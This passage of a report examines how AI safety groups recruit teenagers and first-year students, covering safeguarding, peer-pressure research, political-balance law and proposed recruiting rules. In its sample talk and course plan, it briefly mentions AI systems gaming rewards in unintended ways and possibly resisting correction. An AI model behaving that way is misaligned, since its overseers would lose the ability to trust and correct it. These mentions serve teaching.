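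CFAR blames its focus on improving lessons over vetting volunteers, and its reliance on the judgement of staff whom he had encouraged to ignore their instinctive reactions to him. It concluded that it had undervalued procedures "designed to work well even when the people involved are subject to manipulation". Salamon later listed the instinct to avoid someone you dislike among the habits that CFAR's teaching could weaken. An organisation that encourages people to question such instincts needs strict rules for its volunteers more than most organisations do.

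CFAR has since stopped running programmes for minors. ESPR got a new director in 2019 and moved to a separate organisation in Czechia. A commenter on Shlegeris's post, which mentioned the risk of abuse in one line, called this history a strong reason not to expand such programmes until somebody showed that they had learned from it.

The Centre for Effective Altruism later tried to spread the lessons. In December 2021 its community health adviser, Julia Wise, asked anyone running projects with pupils to get in touch. *What should all camps for high schoolers have?* (Messinger, 2022) gives inexperienced camp organisers checklists for handling panic attacks, homesickness, bullying and students who want to go home early. It also lists clarity of purpose and transparency among the things every camp should have. Wise, Sasi and Messinger (2022) wrote *Our boring advice for teens* after noticing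 how many teenagers had joined the community. The campaign group PauseAI has a *Safeguarding Protocol* that covers minors at its protests and retreats and on its public chat server, where they could most easily join without anyone knowing their age.

### What changes between 13 and 18

*Youth Ministry* (Voyce, 2026), a training session for church youth workers, gives a common summary of adolescence, in which teenagers become more sensitive to rewards and to their peers while they are still developing the ability to pause, plan ahead and weigh long-term consequences. Voyce doesn't conclude that adults should keep teenagers from taking risks, because teenagers learn judgement by taking them.

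In 2015 Lisa Knoll and colleagues asked 563 visitors to London's Science Museum, aged 8 to 59, to rate how risky everyday activities were, then showed them ratings that supposedly came from other people and asked again. People of every age moved towards the others' ratings, and younger people moved further. Most age groups were influenced more by adults than by teenagers, but those aged 12 to 14 were influenced more by teenagers. A group discussing AI is in a similar situation, because its members are judging how worried to be. However, the study asked about familiar activities, such as crossing a road on a red light, and a pupil has even less experience of her own to rely on when the subject is extinction.

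The evidence is mixed on whether people keep getting better at resisting peer pressure after 18. In a 2007 questionnaire study by Laurence Steinberg and Kathryn Monahan, more than 3,600 people aged 10 to 30 reported how well they resisted their peers. Reported resistance rose steadily from 14 to 18 and changed little after that. But in an earlier experiment by Margo Gardner and Steinberg, people played a driving game in which they could risk a crash by continuing after a traffic light turned yellow. Playing in front of friends made 13- to 16-year-olds take many more risks and 18- to 22-year-olds somewhat more, but made little difference to adults over 24. People may overestimate how well they resist their friends, so the experiment is probably stronger evidence.

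Steinberg and others have found that by about 16, people reason as well as adults on tests they take calmly and alone, but do worse than adults when they are excited or among friends. If so, a 16-year-old can judge an argument about AI well when she has the material and a quiet evening to consider it, but she is much worse placed to decide late at night at a residential camp, among new friends who have all made up their minds.

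### Rules for other people who approach minors

In England, the Education Act 1996 forbids schools to promote partisan political views in lessons and requires them to present opposing views in a balanced way when political issues come up. The duty falls on the school, so a teacher who invites a speaker remains responsible for what pupils hear.

A court has applied that law to a warning of catastrophe. In 2007 Stewart Dimmock, a school governor, challenged the government's decision to send schools Al Gore's climate film, *An Inconvenient Truth*. The judge found the film broadly accurate but partisan, and listed nine points on which it departed from mainstream science. One was its suggestion that the sea might soon rise by up to 20 feet, which he called alarmist because scientists expected such a rise to take thousands of years. Schools could show the film as long as teachers had notes correcting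 these points. The judge took balance to mean treating the subject fairly and dispassionately, not giving each side equal time.

The case is relevant to AI because the judge accepted the danger but objected to the timescale. Government guidance from 2022 also separates the science of climate change, which isn't a political issue, from what to do about it, which may be. Likewise, a speaker can explain how an AI system might escape control without taking a political side, but a call to halt AI development is political, and pupils should hear the arguments against it. Because experts disagree far more about extinction from AI than about whether the planet is warming, a speaker also has to present the disagreement about the danger itself, whatever the law requires.

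Safeguarding rules protect minors from harmful adults, and student groups in Britain already fall under them. Warwick SU's *Safeguarding guidelines for Club/Society activities* says that a society inviting pupils must write a risk assessment, have a teacher or guardian accompany the pupils, contact the school's safeguarding officer, and put at least two committee members through the university's safeguarding training. Meeting the same pupils more than once may require criminal record checks. LSE's *Safeguarding guidance and procedures* treats anyone under 18 as a child when the university's own recruiters visit schools or meet applicants online. The University of Essex's *Safeguarding guidance for online activities and services to children* extends the protection to messaging, webinars and one-to-one mentoring, which are how Leaf and Non-Trivial work. Imperial College London's *Guidance on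 safeguarding risk assessments for under 18s* asks organisers to consider the length, frequency and intensity of their contact with young people, and a ten-day camp differs greatly from a single talk on these measures.

Armies ask much more of minors than any AI safety group does. A United Nations agreement on children in armed conflict lets countries accept volunteers under 18 only if they join freely, know fully what the duties involve, and have their parents' informed consent. Britain takes recruits from 16 with a parent's consent and lets them leave before they turn 18. The United States takes them from 17 with a parent's consent, and requires schools that receive federal money to give recruiters pupils' contact details unless parents object.

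Students don't sign a contract to attend a course on AI, so requiring a consent form for every lesson would be excessive. But a recruiter who hopes that a 16-year-old will devote her working life to a cause can still adopt the easier parts of a consent process. He can tell her parents what he hopes for, tell her about the rejections and short contracts as well as the mission, and make it easy for her to leave. The American rule on contact details is a poor model because it treats silence as consent.

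### A talk to a class of 16-year-olds

Suppose an English school invites the organiser who thinks AI has a one in five chance of killing everyone. The school should see his slides beforehand, tell parents the subject, and keep a teacher in the room. It should avoid the last lesson on a Friday, so that any pupil who is upset has somewhere to go the next day. He might begin like this:

> Some of the people building advanced AI think it could kill everyone. I'd put the chance at about one in five. Plenty of researchers think it's close to zero. I'll go through the argument one step at a time, and I'd like you to look for the weakest step. It isn't your job to fix this, and you don't have to decide anything today. If it bothers you later, you can talk to Ms Evans, who has all my slides.

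He can then set out the argument so that pupils can see where people disagree:

1. AI systems sometimes earn their rewards in ways nobody wanted. Hardly any researcher disputes this, and the class can look at real examples.
2. Companies will build systems that are better than people at most things. Many experts expect this, but they disagree about when, so he should give a range of dates and not only his own.
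3. Some of these systems will have lasting goals of their own and will resist correction. Sceptics often stop here.
4. Nobody will catch the problem in time. Some people who accept the third step reject this one.

A sceptic, ideally one who has seen the organiser's slides, should present the other side in person or on video. Before any discussion, pupils should privately write down which step of the argument they find weakest. Knoll's experiment suggests that they will move towards whatever their neighbours say, and a written answer lets them compare that with what they first thought. For the same reason, the organiser shouldn't ask for a show of hands on how frightened everyone is.

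Pupils will ask what they can do. Research on frightening messages suggests that a recruiter shouldn't warn them of a danger without offering a response, but a 16-year-old has little power over AI. The recruiter can explain what researchers, companies and governments are doing, and say that it is reasonable either to follow the news or to ignore the subject until after exams. Any career advice should still be good for the pupils if the recruiter turns out to be wrong about AI. For example, a recruiter could encourage pupils who like mathematics to keep studying it, but shouldn't tell anyone to give up medicine.

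A recruiter speaking at a school should never tell pupils that they may die before they turn thirty, that they are among the few who could help, or that applications for a course close at midnight. He also shouldn't collect their email addresses. If he wants pupils to know about Leaf or a summer camp, he can give the details to the school, which can send the information home for pupils and parents to read together.

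This talk would probably recruit fewer people on the day than an alarming one. But if the speaker believes his argument, he should expect some pupils to accept it after looking for a weak step, and those are the pupils worth recruiting.

### What changes for first-year students

At 18, a student legally needs nobody's permission to join a group, fly to a retreat or change her degree, but some first-years are younger. According to Imperial College Union's *Under 18s*, 16- and 17-year-olds may join most student groups but may not take part in activities that are residential or outside the UK. A 17-year-old first-year at Imperial could therefore attend an AI safety group's introductory course but would have to miss its retreat.

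Turning 18 changes a student's legal position more than her character. If Gardner and Steinberg are right, she will be more open to her friends' influence at 18 than at 25. Her situation matters more than her age, however. A school pupil who hears a frightening talk goes home to people who already knew her, while a first-year may have left all those people a week ago and may be having dinner with the speaker. If the AI safety group is the first to befriend her, by November its members may be the only people she can talk to about whether the group is right.

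First-year students are less settled than they look. In the United States they often haven't chosen a major, and the former Columbia president converted within months of his introductory course. Salamon guessed that intense workshops suit people who have a stable life to return to. Most first-years don't yet have one at university, though many could by spring.

An organiser therefore has the same duties about honesty and disagreement to a first-year as to the class of 16-year-olds, but he can speak to her directly, without involving a teacher or writing to her parents. Because the teacher, the school and the parents no longer slow things down, he has to do some of the slowing down himself. He could welcome her to the course in her first term but wait until the second to raise retreats or her career. He could also encourage her to join a club that has nothing to do with AI, and suggest that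 she discuss any large decision with somebody who knew her at school.

Some organisers will find this delay condescending. An 18-year-old can vote and, in many countries, join the army without anyone's permission, and a student who arrives already convinced may resent having to wait. The delay would apply only to what the organiser proposes. If she asks about a research project in October, he should answer her fully. Others will say that with five years left before a catastrophe, nobody can spare a term. She can spend that term learning mathematics and programming and reading both sides, which she would need to do anyway, and if the argument is sound, she can still act on it in January.

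## What rules for recruiting have been proposed, and have groups adopted them?

Few people outside an AI safety group check how it recruits adult students. Most proposals for better recruiting come from organisers, who publish them as advice to one another. Groups have adopted a few of these ideas, more often to keep students attending than to protect their judgement.

### Learning to argue both sides

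In 2023, a writer on the EA Forum attributed weak reasoning in AI safety groups to the groups' desire to get people working on AI safety, which gives organisers little reason to check whether their recruiting arguments are sound. Many organisers also know little about machine learning. An organiser might cite a survey in which researchers put some chance on catastrophe, but not mention how widely experts disagree. In reading groups, students go along with the text or the facilitator. Some skim the reading, notice that they are confused, and still accept the conclusion.

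The writer mostly suggested small changes to meetings. Members would do the reading in the room, and someone would open the discussion by summarising the argument. The facilitator would check that members can make a strong case both for and against it, and would invite disagreement but still push back on bad ideas. The writer also advised organisers not to start conversations in order to persuade anyone, and to help people who already want to do something. Before teaching an argument, organisers would write it out in detail and ask someone who knows machine learning whether current systems behave as it assumes. The main drawback is that half an hour of silent reading takes up a third of a 90-minute meeting.

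The same writer gave reasons why this might matter less than it seems. People may do useful work without their own view of why AI is dangerous. Students who examine everything may end up confused and do nothing. Organisers might do more good by spending the time on something else. The reasoning in groups may already be good enough. Alignment researchers also disagree about so much that a member who seems to reason badly may just be starting from different assumptions.

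The first reason is the strongest, but it applies to junior researchers with good mentors, not to a student deciding whether to give up medicine, because no mentor has made that choice for her. Disagreement among experts is, if anything, a reason to adopt the proposal, since a member who can state both sides knows more about the field than one who has learned only the facilitator's view.

Doing the reading during meetings is the one idea that has clearly spread. Organisers who voted at a 2024 workshop favoured it, though a guide to their opinions estimated that perhaps most groups still set the reading as homework. Khire and colleagues report that Georgia Tech's technical cohorts of 2025–26 finished at about half their starting size, and that many participants stopped reading or attending. The group may move the reading back into longer sessions. One *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* (2026)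 already serves dinner at a weekly meeting and asks for no work outside it.

At the University of Buenos Aires, organisers split each session. Students who have done the reading discuss open questions, and the rest get a brief summary from the facilitator. This keeps everybody in the course, but students who hear only the summary have little to disagree with.

A facilitator at BlueDot Impact, which teaches online, recommends that participants who haven't prepared reschedule rather than read in the room. The facilitator found that those who sat in silently disrupted the session and often came unprepared again. BlueDot can move them to another group because it runs many at once, but a club with one session a week can't. Nobody appears to have tested which method leaves students better able to explain the arguments.

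Groups have published much less about teaching members to argue both sides. The nearest example is the second session in BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024), where participants vote on six statements, such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs". They then pair up to find which beliefs explain their differences, and finish by writing down what they learned, including anything they changed their minds about. However, they vote in a shared table beside their own names, so a student who is unsure can look at everyone else's answers first. BlueDot replaced these plans with updated ones in June 2024.

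An organiser who had recently met other British EA organisers doubted that inviting criticism changes much by itself. A group can listen to objections the way a church may listen to a doubting member, assuming that he will come back to the faith. The organiser said that commonly, someone new to AI safety raises doubts and is sent links to posts that answer them. When she raises a point nobody has answered, the conversation becomes awkward and she stops coming. The organiser wanted group leaders to voice their own doubts, accept that some people will decide the field isn't for them, and replace many courses with weekly socials and unplanned conversations.

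The diagnosis is good, but the organiser recommends friendship partly because it makes people stay, and that also makes disagreeing harder.

### Skills in place of discussion

Another proposal would rely less on warnings of doom to attract students. Joshc had run marketing for Columbia's EA group. One of its posters invited students to scan a code and talk about AI. People applied, but not the talented machine learning students the group wanted. Joshc concluded that ambitious students would rather build their careers than have philosophical discussions, and recommended copying Machine Learning at Berkeley, a club whose 50 members each spend 15 unpaid hours a week on courses and projects. The club admits about 7 percent of applicants, and its projects often become published papers.

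Even if the warnings are wrong, students benefit from a club like that because they keep the skills they learn. It would also show organisers which students are capable, which a discussion group does poorly. Joshc still wanted members to think extinction risk was important, but thought that discussing it needn't be the main reason to join.

The Oxford group offered research projects after an introductory course. One of its organisers worried that so many students want research experience that a group starting with projects might train people whose real interest is making AI more powerful. Joshc suggested running a training programme before the projects so organisers could gauge who cared about safety. Joshc added that the social atmosphere might matter most, if the club talked about AI risk at its socials and invited safety researchers to dinner.

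That is the weakest part of the plan for anyone worried about pressure, because students may adopt the opinion at dinner without learning the reasons for it.

#### What happened to the groups that tried it

Joshc's example of this approach is an AI safety group at the University of Southern California (USC), where organisers combined an introduction to extinction risk with many technical projects. Thirty students with strong backgrounds in machine learning joined in the first term. The group doesn't seem to have lasted, since *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) lists USC among the strong universities without an AI safety group. It gives no reason, but student clubs often fold when their leaders graduate, so the group's apparent end is not evidence that students disliked the format.

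*Lessons from a Year of University AI Safety Field Building*, a review of 2024–25 by the organisers of Georgia Tech's AI safety group, describes new study groups in which students worked through a research engineering curriculum and held one another accountable. Eight people had joined, and most planned to become full-time safety researchers. A year later, Khire and colleagues report that the organisers have ended the study groups, and that only two of about 40 participants still work with the Georgia Tech group. The organisers had offered mentoring on request, and concluded that a demanding curriculum needs more contact than that. They now run self-contained workshops of two to three hours.

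Georgia Tech's research projects also struggled. The organisers formed and supervised six teams, and expect two to produce publishable work, both much later than planned. Participants and supervisors said they lacked time. The organisers also asked members to choose mentors from the SPAR research programme's list, propose follow-up ideas and try them for a week or two, but nobody went on to an independent project.

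The groups at Harvard and MIT had more success with technical work, but they began with discussion. Both grew out of one group of about 15 students who read papers together each week. In December 2022, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment wrote that one of their mistakes was doing too much introductory teaching, which left too little time for engineering practice and advanced reading. Chin and Rodskog now count both groups among the field's strongest sources of talent. Harvard and MIT attract exceptional students anyway, but the groups' history suggests that technical projects work better after discussion than as an introduction.

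Most organisers seem to agree that introductory courses don't need hands-on content. At the 2024 workshop, they voted 7 to 2.5 against the claim that even these courses should have it, and 7 to 5 in favour of research projects afterwards. Georgia Tech's organisers are moving further from Joshc's model. They plan to spend less of the introductory course on technical papers and more on strategy and the case for AI safety. That will make the course easier to follow, but also more like the persuasion that critics complain about.

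### If only a few years remain

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, which an organiser wrote after a January 2025 workshop in Berkeley, assumes that human researchers may soon be obsolete. Its author recommends giving priority to graduate students, running selective programmes for skilled people, and holding small gatherings for those who already know the field rather than large events. The author also suggests that technical students who can't contribute to safety research within three years might go into AI policy instead, and that organisers who already do useful research should protect their research time. One commenter regretted much of the time they had spent starting a college club and thought their direct work had done far more good.

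Groups have only partly followed this strategy. Georgia Tech's organisers planned in 2025 to spend less time training new undergraduates, partly because of AI timelines. Undergraduates made up 18 of the roughly 58 people they accepted for the technical course in autumn 2025, but 38 of 68 in spring 2026. The organisers did hold one-to-one meetings with about eight new professors, as the strategy advises.

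Kairos considered moving much of its effort away from beginners, but it is now doing more for university groups because its most promising participants seem to become useful within months.

#### Does urgency excuse haste?

Suppose a group waits one term, about 12 weeks, before it talks with a student about her career. If AI will replace human researchers in five years, the wait uses up about 5 percent of the time she has to contribute. If it will do so in two years, the wait uses up about 12 percent. But mistakes also use up a larger share of her time when the timeline is short. A year spent on a problem she chose without understanding the reasons takes up a fifth of five years, or half of two.

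By this reckoning, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that wasted year by about 23 percentage points, because 12 weeks is 23 percent of a year. That is a lot to expect of one term. But if she spends most of the term learning mathematics and programming she needs anyway, the real delay might be three weeks, and a fall of six points would be enough. The number of years left doesn't change this calculation, because an organiser who expects AI sooner has proportionally more to lose from both delay and carelessness.

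The student's risk depends on the forecast. If she leaves university and AI takes another 15 years, she bears the consequences, not the recruiter. An organiser at the University of Chicago, commenting on Georgia Tech's review, said that three students there had dropped out, and that the people most serious about short timelines tend to drop out. The organiser thought it made sense for those who stay to plan for five years or more, but admitted to being biased by doubts about the short forecasts. Very short timelines are a reason to give an eager, skilled student something useful to do at once, but a poor reason to skip the objections, which take less than an hour to read.

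#### Emotional support

*The Short Timelines Strategy* also contains the most direct response to students' distress. Its author expects some students to find academic pressure crushing when combined with "the fear of you and everyone you love dying soon", especially if nobody around them understands. Emotional support might then become a group's most important function. The paper suggests that leaders take breaks openly, share what helps them cope, start meetings by asking how people are, and organise events that have nothing to do with AI.

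This is humane advice, but the group may have taught the student the fear it is now helping her to manage. The suggested friendships are also all inside the group, so she may come to depend on it more. Student leaders have no training in this kind of support. An organiser should know how to reach the university's counselling service, and tell members before anyone needs it. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) handbook for EA organisers has pages on responding to mental health crises, avoiding burnout and "activities to be cautious about". Khire and colleagues' advice to other AI safety groups covers typos, punctuality and food, but not members' wellbeing.

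### What the support organisations tell groups

In July 2022, Jessica McCurdy published the advice that CEA gave to new EA groups. She told organisers to admit what they don't know and to see themselves as fellow explorers, not teachers. Their job was "not to evangelize or persuade", and they should present the group as an opportunity without making anyone feel guilty. If someone stops coming and doesn't return after a few messages, organisers should accept it. But they should notice who leaves, since a group that loses disproportionately many women, ethnic minorities or poorer students may be unwelcoming in ways unrelated to its ideas.

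Under the same advice, organisers should concentrate on the most engaged members, because someone who devotes a career to a carefully chosen problem may do far more good than someone who changes a few donations. An organiser who follows both parts must avoid persuading people but give most attention to those who agree most readily. This is Hawking's Alice and Bob problem again, and the advice doesn't resolve it.

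One commenter thought organisers already tend to be too humble. The commenter argued that newcomers who ask "what about X?" often want to know what EA thinks about X, and that a clear answer with reasons is more honest than saying the movement respects many values. That seems right, provided the organiser also says who disagrees.

CEA's advice was for EA groups. AI safety groups mostly look to Kairos for guidance. Its Pathfinder fellowship includes workshops on outreach and on running courses, and a resource centre with dozens of articles on managing a group. Kairos's public descriptions list what organisers receive, but contain no rules about disclosing aims, teaching objections or avoiding pressure. Mentors may well cover these subjects in private.

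Kairos could easily set such rules. *The Short Timelines Strategy* reminds organisers that groups funded by Open Philanthropy may not lobby or take part in political activity, and tells them to read their agreements carefully. A funder that can forbid lobbying can also require a group to tell students who funds it. Kairos is already in contact with organisers because, according to Covarrubias and Topaz, its mentors help them draft their budgets.

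With funding from Kairos, Chin and Rodskog look for capable students and convince them to start groups. In a 20-minute introductory call, they assess candidates' commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety, initiative and free time. Like CEA's interviewers, they could also spend five minutes on the best objection, since a founder who can't answer it will probably run a course that avoids it.

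#### BlueDot's course as a model

BlueDot Impact has more influence on what students learn than either organisation, because many groups adapt its curricula. It says it has trained 12,000 people in all. Most of its students now start with *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course taken over five weeks or five days. The course is for people who don't think the companies building AGI have a serious plan, and who have "a bias toward action". The course page quotes four leaders, none of whom doubts that AI will become very powerful. One is David Sacks, a critic of AI doomers, who called AGI "a potential successor species".

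The course covers "Examining the objections" near the end of the fourth of its five units, after units on the race to build AGI, what drives progress, and ways AI could do harm. Students then write their own assessment before the last unit, on how to contribute. This is much better than leaving objections out. But someone who starts the five-day version on Monday reaches the objections on Thursday, then chooses a focus and makes a plan on Friday. An adult who has signed up to change careers may want that pace. A student group that adapts the course for first-years could spread the last two units over a term.

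BlueDot Impact's *Running Versions of Our Courses (2026)* (2026) lets student groups use the materials without asking, but they must credit BlueDot and make clear who is running the course. BlueDot also asks them to report how many people finished, what went wrong and whether any "standout participants" deserve its attention, but not how many participants could explain the arguments. Students should know from the start that an organiser may pass their names to BlueDot.

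### A short list

The proposals and the evidence on fear and pressure support six rules, though nobody has issued them as a set. The selection is this report's synthesis, as are the parts of individual rules marked that way in the table.

| Rule | Where it comes from | What groups do |
|---|---|---|
| Tell students what the group wants and who pays | BlueDot Impact requires groups to say who runs a course. Naming the funder is synthesis. | Most organisers who voted favoured naming catastrophic risk. No published rule covers funding. |
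| Teach the strongest objections from the first meeting | The 2023 proposal on arguing both sides. Starting at the first meeting is synthesis. | BlueDot Impact covers them in the fourth unit of five. |
| Allow time before any large decision | Synthesis, drawing on research ethics | No published examples |
| Encourage friends and advisers outside the group | The head of CEA's university team, replying to critics in 2023 | No published figures |
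| Make leaving easy | McCurdy | Unknown |
| Measure understanding as well as numbers | The 2023 proposal suggests checking it. Recording the results is synthesis. | Groups publish applications, attendance and jobs. |

Some of these rules have bigger drawbacks than others. Organisers who name their funder may lose a few suspicious students. Giving students time to decide means leaving some retreat places empty, since those who need a week may miss the booking date. Making it easy to leave will lose some undecided students who would have welcomed a third reminder. Leaving also has to be easy after recruitment. A commenter on Kairos's funding announcement wanted a robust programme for people who come to think their work is making AI more dangerous, and doubted that the field had a good record of helping them leave.

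Measuring understanding takes little effort, and organisers would learn the most from it. Georgia Tech's organisers estimated in 2025 that fewer than a fifth of course participants became engaged members. If they also knew which participants could state the case that AI is dangerous and the best argument against it, they could tell whether the people who stayed were the ones who understood.

### The first two hours of a course

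BlueDot's 2024 plans for its first discussion session gave 45 of the 110 minutes to an exercise in which participants imagined that, within 24 hours, a secretive company would release an AI able to do many remote jobs, and that they were the only outsiders who knew. Partway through, they learned that North Korea had stolen the system. Participants knew this was fiction, but the exercise had newcomers rehearse the rushed invitation's message that disaster is close, time is short and only they can help.

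In an icebreaker the week before, participants agreed on rules for discussion, including how to handle disagreement, a practice worth copying. They also imagined that the course had been a "wild success" and described how their lives had changed. That was a strange exercise to give them before they had heard the arguments.

Here is a different first session, for eight students and the organiser who thinks AI has a one in five chance of killing everyone.

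| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Dinner. The organiser explains what the course is about, what he believes and who pays. |
| 10–15 | Students write down, for themselves only, how likely they think a catastrophe is and what they plan to do after university. |
| 15–40 | Everyone reads two printed articles of equal length. One argues that AI could cause extinction and the other that it almost certainly won't. |
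| 40–50 | The organiser shows a small program that has learned to score points in a way its maker didn't intend. Students suggest why. |
| 50–55 | Break |
| 55–75 | In pairs, students take ten minutes each to explain the article they found less convincing, as fairly as they can. |
| 75–100 | The group looks for the first point on which the two articles disagree. The organiser gives his own view last. |
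| 100–110 | Students write two sentences for the warning and two against it, and hand them in without names. Then they reread their private notes. |
| 110–120 | The organiser describes next week's topic, explains how to leave the course, and says whom to talk to if the subject is upsetting. He doesn't mention jobs, retreats or applications. |

He might open like this:

> Most of this course is about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. I think there's about a one in five chance that it kills everyone. Plenty of people who know more than I do think it's close to zero, and you'll read one of them tonight. Kairos paid for the pizza, with money from a foundation called Coefficient Giving. They'd like more people to work on this, and so would I. You're welcome here even if you never work on it.

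The silent reading and the arguments for each side come from the 2023 proposal. The pair work adapts an exercise from BlueDot's second session, in which one student teaches a case to another until the second can explain it from memory. The demonstration borrows a little from Joshc's argument for practical work. The opening speech, the private notes, the anonymous sentences and the ban on career talk are this report's own synthesis, and nobody has tested the session as a whole.

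It covers less ground than an ordinary first session because students read only two articles. It is also harder for the organiser, who has to find a sceptic's article that a sceptic would choose and know the subject well enough to answer questions about both. If he can't, he should ask a graduate student or professor to join him, preferably one who disagrees with him.

He needs about fifteen minutes to read the anonymous sentences. If six of the eight students can state the warning but only two can state an objection, he has taught only one side, whatever he intended, and should begin the second session with the sceptic's article. If nobody can state either, the reading was too hard. He should keep the slips and ask the same question in the last week, when he can also see how many of the eight students are still attending.
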